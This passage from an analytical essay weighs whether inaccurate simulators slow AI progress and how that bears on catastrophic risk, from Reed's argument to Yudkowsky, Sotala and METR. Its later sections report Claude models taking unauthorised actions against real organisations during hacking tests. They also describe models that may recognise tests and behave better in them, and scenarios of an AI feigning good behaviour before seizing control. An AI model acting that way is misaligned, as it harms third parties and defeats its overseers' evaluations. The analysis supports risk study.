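To find out which limit matters more, one would train policies in four ways, pairing an ordinary and a more accurate simulator with an ordinary and a better algorithm, then test all of them in the real world. Write $R_{sa}$ for real performance, where $s$ is 1 for the more accurate simulator, $a$ is 1 for the better algorithm, and both are otherwise 0. The separate gains are

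$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} = R_{10} - R_{00}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{alg}} = R_{01} - R_{00},$$

and the extra gain from having both is

$$I = R_{11} - R_{10} - R_{01} + R_{00}.$$

If $I$ is large, each improvement is worth little without the other, and there is no single bottleneck.

Amigo and colleagues come closest to this, with three of the four combinations. For the arm that pushed a T-shaped block, the successes out of ten were $R_{10} = 1$, $R_{01} = 0$ and $R_{11} = 9$. They didn't test the crude model with PPO, but it would probably also have failed every time. In that case $\Delta_{\text{sim}}$ is 1, $\Delta_{\text{alg}}$ is 0 and $I$ is 8, so almost the whole gain came from combining the two changes. The pattern was similar for the humanoid.

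Other experiments are less complete. Hwangbo and colleagues varied only the simulator. Orsula and colleagues varied both the simulator and the algorithm for their rover, and the algorithm mattered much more, but their most accurate simulator also offered less variety. Truong and colleagues' simulators also differed in more than accuracy, since the simpler one supplied more practice.

The fairness of a test also depends on how much the simulator and the learning algorithm are each improved. A large change to either will look more important than a small change to the other, as when a very bad motor model is replaced with a good one but PPO is only slightly refined. The most useful comparison would spend the same amount of money on improving each. It would also include a policy that practises only on the real machine, to show whether the simulator is worth having.

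For language-model agents, the equivalent would be to train some with simulated customers and others with real ones, using the same two learning algorithms for each group, and to test all four resulting agents on real customers. The study that replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people did so only in testing. Using people in training would mean paying them to hold many thousands of conversations with half-trained agents.

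## What does the answer change about catastrophic risk from AI?

It is expensive to pay people to talk to half-trained agents or to let half-trained robots practise in real kitchens, and that expense may offer some protection. Many researchers fear that an AI system could become far more capable than people, escape their control and do catastrophic harm. A system that could practise everything it needed inside a data centre might become dangerous within months, and few people outside the company that built it would notice. Dangerous abilities should arrive more slowly, and more people should see them coming, if the system has to practise on real customers, machines and laboratories.

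### Reed's five steps

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the case for the slower picture. A common forecast says that AI systems will soon do AI research without human help, that each generation will build a better one, and that superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task) will follow quickly. Reed thinks AI may well take over AI research, but doubts that superintelligence would quickly follow:

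1. Agents get good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their agents would need to practise most things.
3. Greater sample efficiency can't fix this, because for most tasks the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulators can't supply the data either.
5. So agents will have to get it by working in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to keep getting better at benchmarks but not much better at anything else. The strong claim about simulators was that general AI has to wait for a realistic world, physical or virtual. On Reed's view, a virtual one wouldn't be enough.

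The evidence for step 1 is that AI's abilities are uneven. Reed cites an account from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of an engineer spending a week on an environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Reed argues that if practice on one task carried over well to others, AI companies would have shown it by now.

Results since then have weakened this step. When Reed wrote in May 2026, leading models did very badly on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, but by September GPT-6 Astra had mastered them. OpenAI may have trained it on similar games, but the model still had to work out each game's rules for itself. A reader of Reed's essay also pointed out that a network's ability to handle new cases can improve suddenly during training (known as grokking), so progress that has been slow so far may not stay slow.

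For steps 2 and 3, Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. Reed guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Most jobs are in that position now, because the internet has advice about them but no record of anyone doing them. Learning to negotiate or run a company from such text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. More efficient algorithms learn more from each example, so they don't help with jobs that have no examples.

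The claim that there are "no examples" is too strong for many tasks. Emails and court transcripts record real negotiations, and GPT-5.2 did fairly well with real customers in τ-bench because it was trained on so much human writing. Reed's best example is harder to answer, since no company has data showing which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine's army most. As Reed admits, a company could create some of the missing data by building its own factories and filming the workers, but that would also take time and money.

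Reed gives two reasons for step 4. The first is that an isolated AI can't tell whether it is getting better at a task if nobody can score the task properly. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passes automatic tests supports this. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that markets reveal what people want through what they buy. Often nobody knows this in advance, including the buyers, so the information doesn't yet exist to be put in a simulator.

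This second reason applies well to launching a product but less well to causing harm. A company has to discover what millions of people want, which someone attacking a power grid doesn't need to know. The attacker does face defenders whose reactions are hard to predict, but predicting them involves much less uncertainty than predicting a whole market.

### Learning quickly after release

A superintelligent system might not need to practise beforehand if it could learn extremely fast in the real world. Reed answers that nobody can develop such a learning algorithm in isolation, because comparing two algorithms requires testing them on a wide range of real problems.

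This seems to be the weakest part of the argument. Developing a fast learner depends more on a simulator's coverage than on its fidelity, because the problems used to test a learning algorithm must be varied and unfamiliar but don't have to resemble the real world closely. Games, programming and mathematics already supply many such problems.

A fast learner still has to wait for results, though. Suppose a new technology takes $n$ rounds of design and testing, one after another. The total time is

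$$T = n\,(t_{\text{think}} + t_{\text{test}}).$$

If development takes 200 rounds, each with a week of thinking and two weeks of testing, it lasts about eleven and a half years. An agent that thinks instantly cuts this to under eight years. If it can also predict results well enough to need only 20 rounds, it finishes in 40 weeks. Thinking faster therefore matters less than predicting accurately, which depends on how good a simulator the agent can build or run internally.

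### Yudkowsky's plan without experiments

An older dispute is about how small $n$ could get. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, thinks such an AI would need few experiments. Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022) quotes an example in which a superintelligent AI designs microscopic machines, gets unsuspecting people to make the first ones, and then kills everyone at once. Yudkowsky points to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as evidence that AI can solve problems critics had thought too hard to compute.

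Yudkowsky also argues that people extract far less from evidence than is theoretically possible. One yes-or-no observation can rule out half of the remaining explanations, so 20 well-chosen observations can narrow a million explanations down to about one. But this works only if the right explanation is among the million and each test splits the remaining ones evenly. Finding such tests is most of the work of explaining the stickiness of a wet glass or the behaviour of a living cell.

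Sokolsky replies that new technology needs trial and error however clever its inventor is. The Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. The first mass-produced mRNA vaccine came 36 years after scientists first made mRNA. Faster projects built on decades of earlier work, including Moderna's first batch of COVID vaccine, which took 45 days. As of 2022, AlphaFold predicted one stable shape per protein, although real proteins move and interact. Sokolsky concludes that an AI would need human hands for at least 30 years.

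The 30-year estimate is weak. One commenter on the essay noted that some of these inventions took decades partly because few people were working on them. Sokolsky's doubts about robots are also partly outdated, since robots walk on unfamiliar ground much better than they did in 2022. But robots still handle objects poorly, and factories depend on people for many jobs that involve handling objects.

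The same commenter's better objection is that an AI could choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict. It would only need to simulate the proteins it decided to use. The robotic fish's designers did something similar when they kept its tail within the range where their simulator was reliable. Choosing predictable designs reduces the number of trials, but the agent has to know where its predictions are reliable.

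A plan with many steps also has to survive small errors at each one. If a plan has $k$ steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds with probability

$$P = p^{k}.$$

A plan with twenty steps, each 95% likely to work, has a 36% chance of success. If the agent can try each step twice, the chance rises to 95%. An untested plan is therefore much more dangerous when its failures go unnoticed or can be undone, so the agent can try again. Hiding a failed attempt is probably easier for an intruder in a computer network than for someone building a factory.

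### How far ahead could an AI predict?

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses the limits of prediction. Weather forecasts get worse further into the future because weather is chaotic, and the same may be true of forecasts about societies. Sotala accepts that these limits are real but sees no reason to think people are close to them, so he disagrees with writers who conclude that extra intelligence soon stops being useful.

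The evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. Its organisers scored them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

$$B = 2\,(f - o)^2,$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. After one year, the best forecasters averaged 0.25 and the others 0.37. After the second year, the best were down to 0.07, which is roughly what someone would score by always giving 81% to the outcome that then occurred. They also predicted events 300 days ahead better than the others predicted events 100 days ahead.

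These forecasters could study the same world as everyone else, so better thinking improves prediction. Sotala adds that people can consider only about three causes at once when they imagine future events, while a computer could handle thousands. But the forecasters had continual feedback from real events, which Reed says an isolated AI would lack. The questions also concerned events only months away. Sotala cites an earlier study by Philip Tetlock in which experts predicted long-term political events no better than newspaper readers did.

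But an agent may not have to predict very far. Reed describes preparing for weeks to play the board game *Twilight Imperium*, only for the plan to fail within minutes, and expects the same to happen to a superintelligence when it leaves the data centre. Sotala draws the opposite conclusion from games, because experts can't plan a whole game in advance either, but they win by reacting better than their opponents. That fits the robots in earlier sections, which worked despite poor simulators when they could correct their mistakes, though correction doesn't help with a step that has to work first time.

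Sotala also asks how much contact with the world each skill requires. Physics would probably need new experiments, but mathematics and software security need little contact, and an AI could learn a lot about people from conversations already posted online. Sotala suggests that skills like these might alone give an AI enough power to take over, and doesn't rule out that happening within days or weeks. If so, Reed could be right about most jobs but still wrong about catastrophic risk.

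### Hacking and AI research

Limits on simulator accuracy offer the least protection in software, because a copy of a program behaves like the original. Recent incidents show that hacking skills work outside the simulator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test, in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access.

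These tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no further cases as serious as the four. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what the models can do than of how often they do it.

Anthropic first described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It attributed them mainly to operational mistakes, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also too ready to dismiss evidence to the contrary. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and added clues that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was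 unmistakable.

Anthropic didn't find a definite cause, but it suggests that practising in so many simulations may bias models towards thinking they are in one. A more accurate simulator wouldn't solve this and could make it worse, because an agent can't tell a perfect simulation from reality. Developers therefore have to train agents to behave well even when they believe they are in a simulation.

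AI research is also easy to practise on computers, because its experiments consist of training and testing models. Results from small models may not hold for large ones, but checking whether they do requires more computing power rather than contact with customers.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

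Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share is below half, because Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress depends on labour $L$, from people and AI together, and computing power for experiments $C$:

$$\text{speed} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}.$$

Doubling labour alone raises the speed of research by 46%, while doubling both labour and computing power doubles it. If the model is roughly right, a shortage of computing power would slow down automated AI research even though its experiments don't need the outside world.

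Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration is self-reinforcing. Reed would expect the same rise on well-defined tasks but would expect it to mean little elsewhere, so METR's estimate can't be used to tell which of them is right. Success on real work is a better test, and the evidence there is mixed. OpenAI's agents are improving quickly at the company's own research tasks but still fail at many of them.

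### Sorting threats by how much practice they need

The table extends Sotala's comparison to some of the threats people worry about most.

| Threat | Where an agent can practise | What it still has to learn in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Copies of real software | How particular networks and their defenders behave |
| Speeding up AI research | The developer's own computers | Whether results hold for larger models and messier work |
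| Manipulating people | Recorded conversations and simulated people | How particular people respond |
| Developing a new weapon in a laboratory | Partial simulations | Whether the design works |
| Replacing human workers with robots | Physics simulators, which are better at walking than at handling objects | Most work with unfamiliar objects, and how to run factories |

It is unclear how much inaccurate simulators limit AI agents' ability to manipulate people. In τ-bench, the agent did only somewhat worse with real customers than with simulated ones. Agents can also practise on real people whenever a company releases them as chatbots or shop assistants, so their ability to manipulate people could improve without better simulators.

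Threats in the last two rows should take longer. Sokolsky notes that making even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, ships and power stations, so an AI that wanted to outlive humanity would first have to replace a vast network of workers. A commenter quoted in the essay adds that no factory runs entirely without people, and that making computer chips takes 14 to 24 weeks even with the machinery in place. These delays don't apply to an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, and they matter less if people help the AI, since people already have hands, laboratories and factories.

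Whether a weapon is new matters, as well as the physical setting. If people have already developed a weapon, they have done the trial and error, so an agent that helps someone copy it has less to discover. Sokolsky grants that AI could make such existing dangers somewhat worse in the near term.

### Harm without mastery

An unreliable agent can still be dangerous. If an attack works only 1% of the time, an agent that can make 1,000 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. A business couldn't use a worker that failed 99% of the time, so an agent might be no threat to most jobs and still be a serious threat to computer security. The Claude incidents suggest that bad judgement can add to the danger, since an agent that understood its situation better might have stopped.

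If agents are held back by a lack of real-world practice, companies have a reason to deploy them as widely as possible. Reed expects AI companies to take over whole industries one at a time to get the data. Each deployment would give agents more skill, more access and more people who depend on them. Sokolsky's own forecast ends badly for this reason. In it, an AI appears around 2040, behaves well for years, and spends decades persuading people to let it run supply chains before it kills them. People in the forecast have time to act during the slow stage, but they conclude from the AI's good behaviour that it is safe.

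Slow progress may not be visible to outsiders, either. A company could collect the data by filming workers in its own factories without revealing much about the results. Even METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, couldn't publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

Reed suggests that policymakers may be paying too much attention to automated AI research and to models that companies use only internally. That suggestion depends on the dangerous skills needing practice in the wider economy. Hacking doesn't, so an internal model could become dangerously good at it before any customer used the model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible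 that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Inaccurate simulators also make it harder to tell whether an agent is safe. After the incidents, Anthropic tested several models in simulated versions of the same situation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. In all the harmful runs, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic is therefore unsure how well these rates predict what the models would do in a real network. It also warns that future models may recognise tests and behave better in them, or act in ways too sophisticated for any test to simulate realistically.
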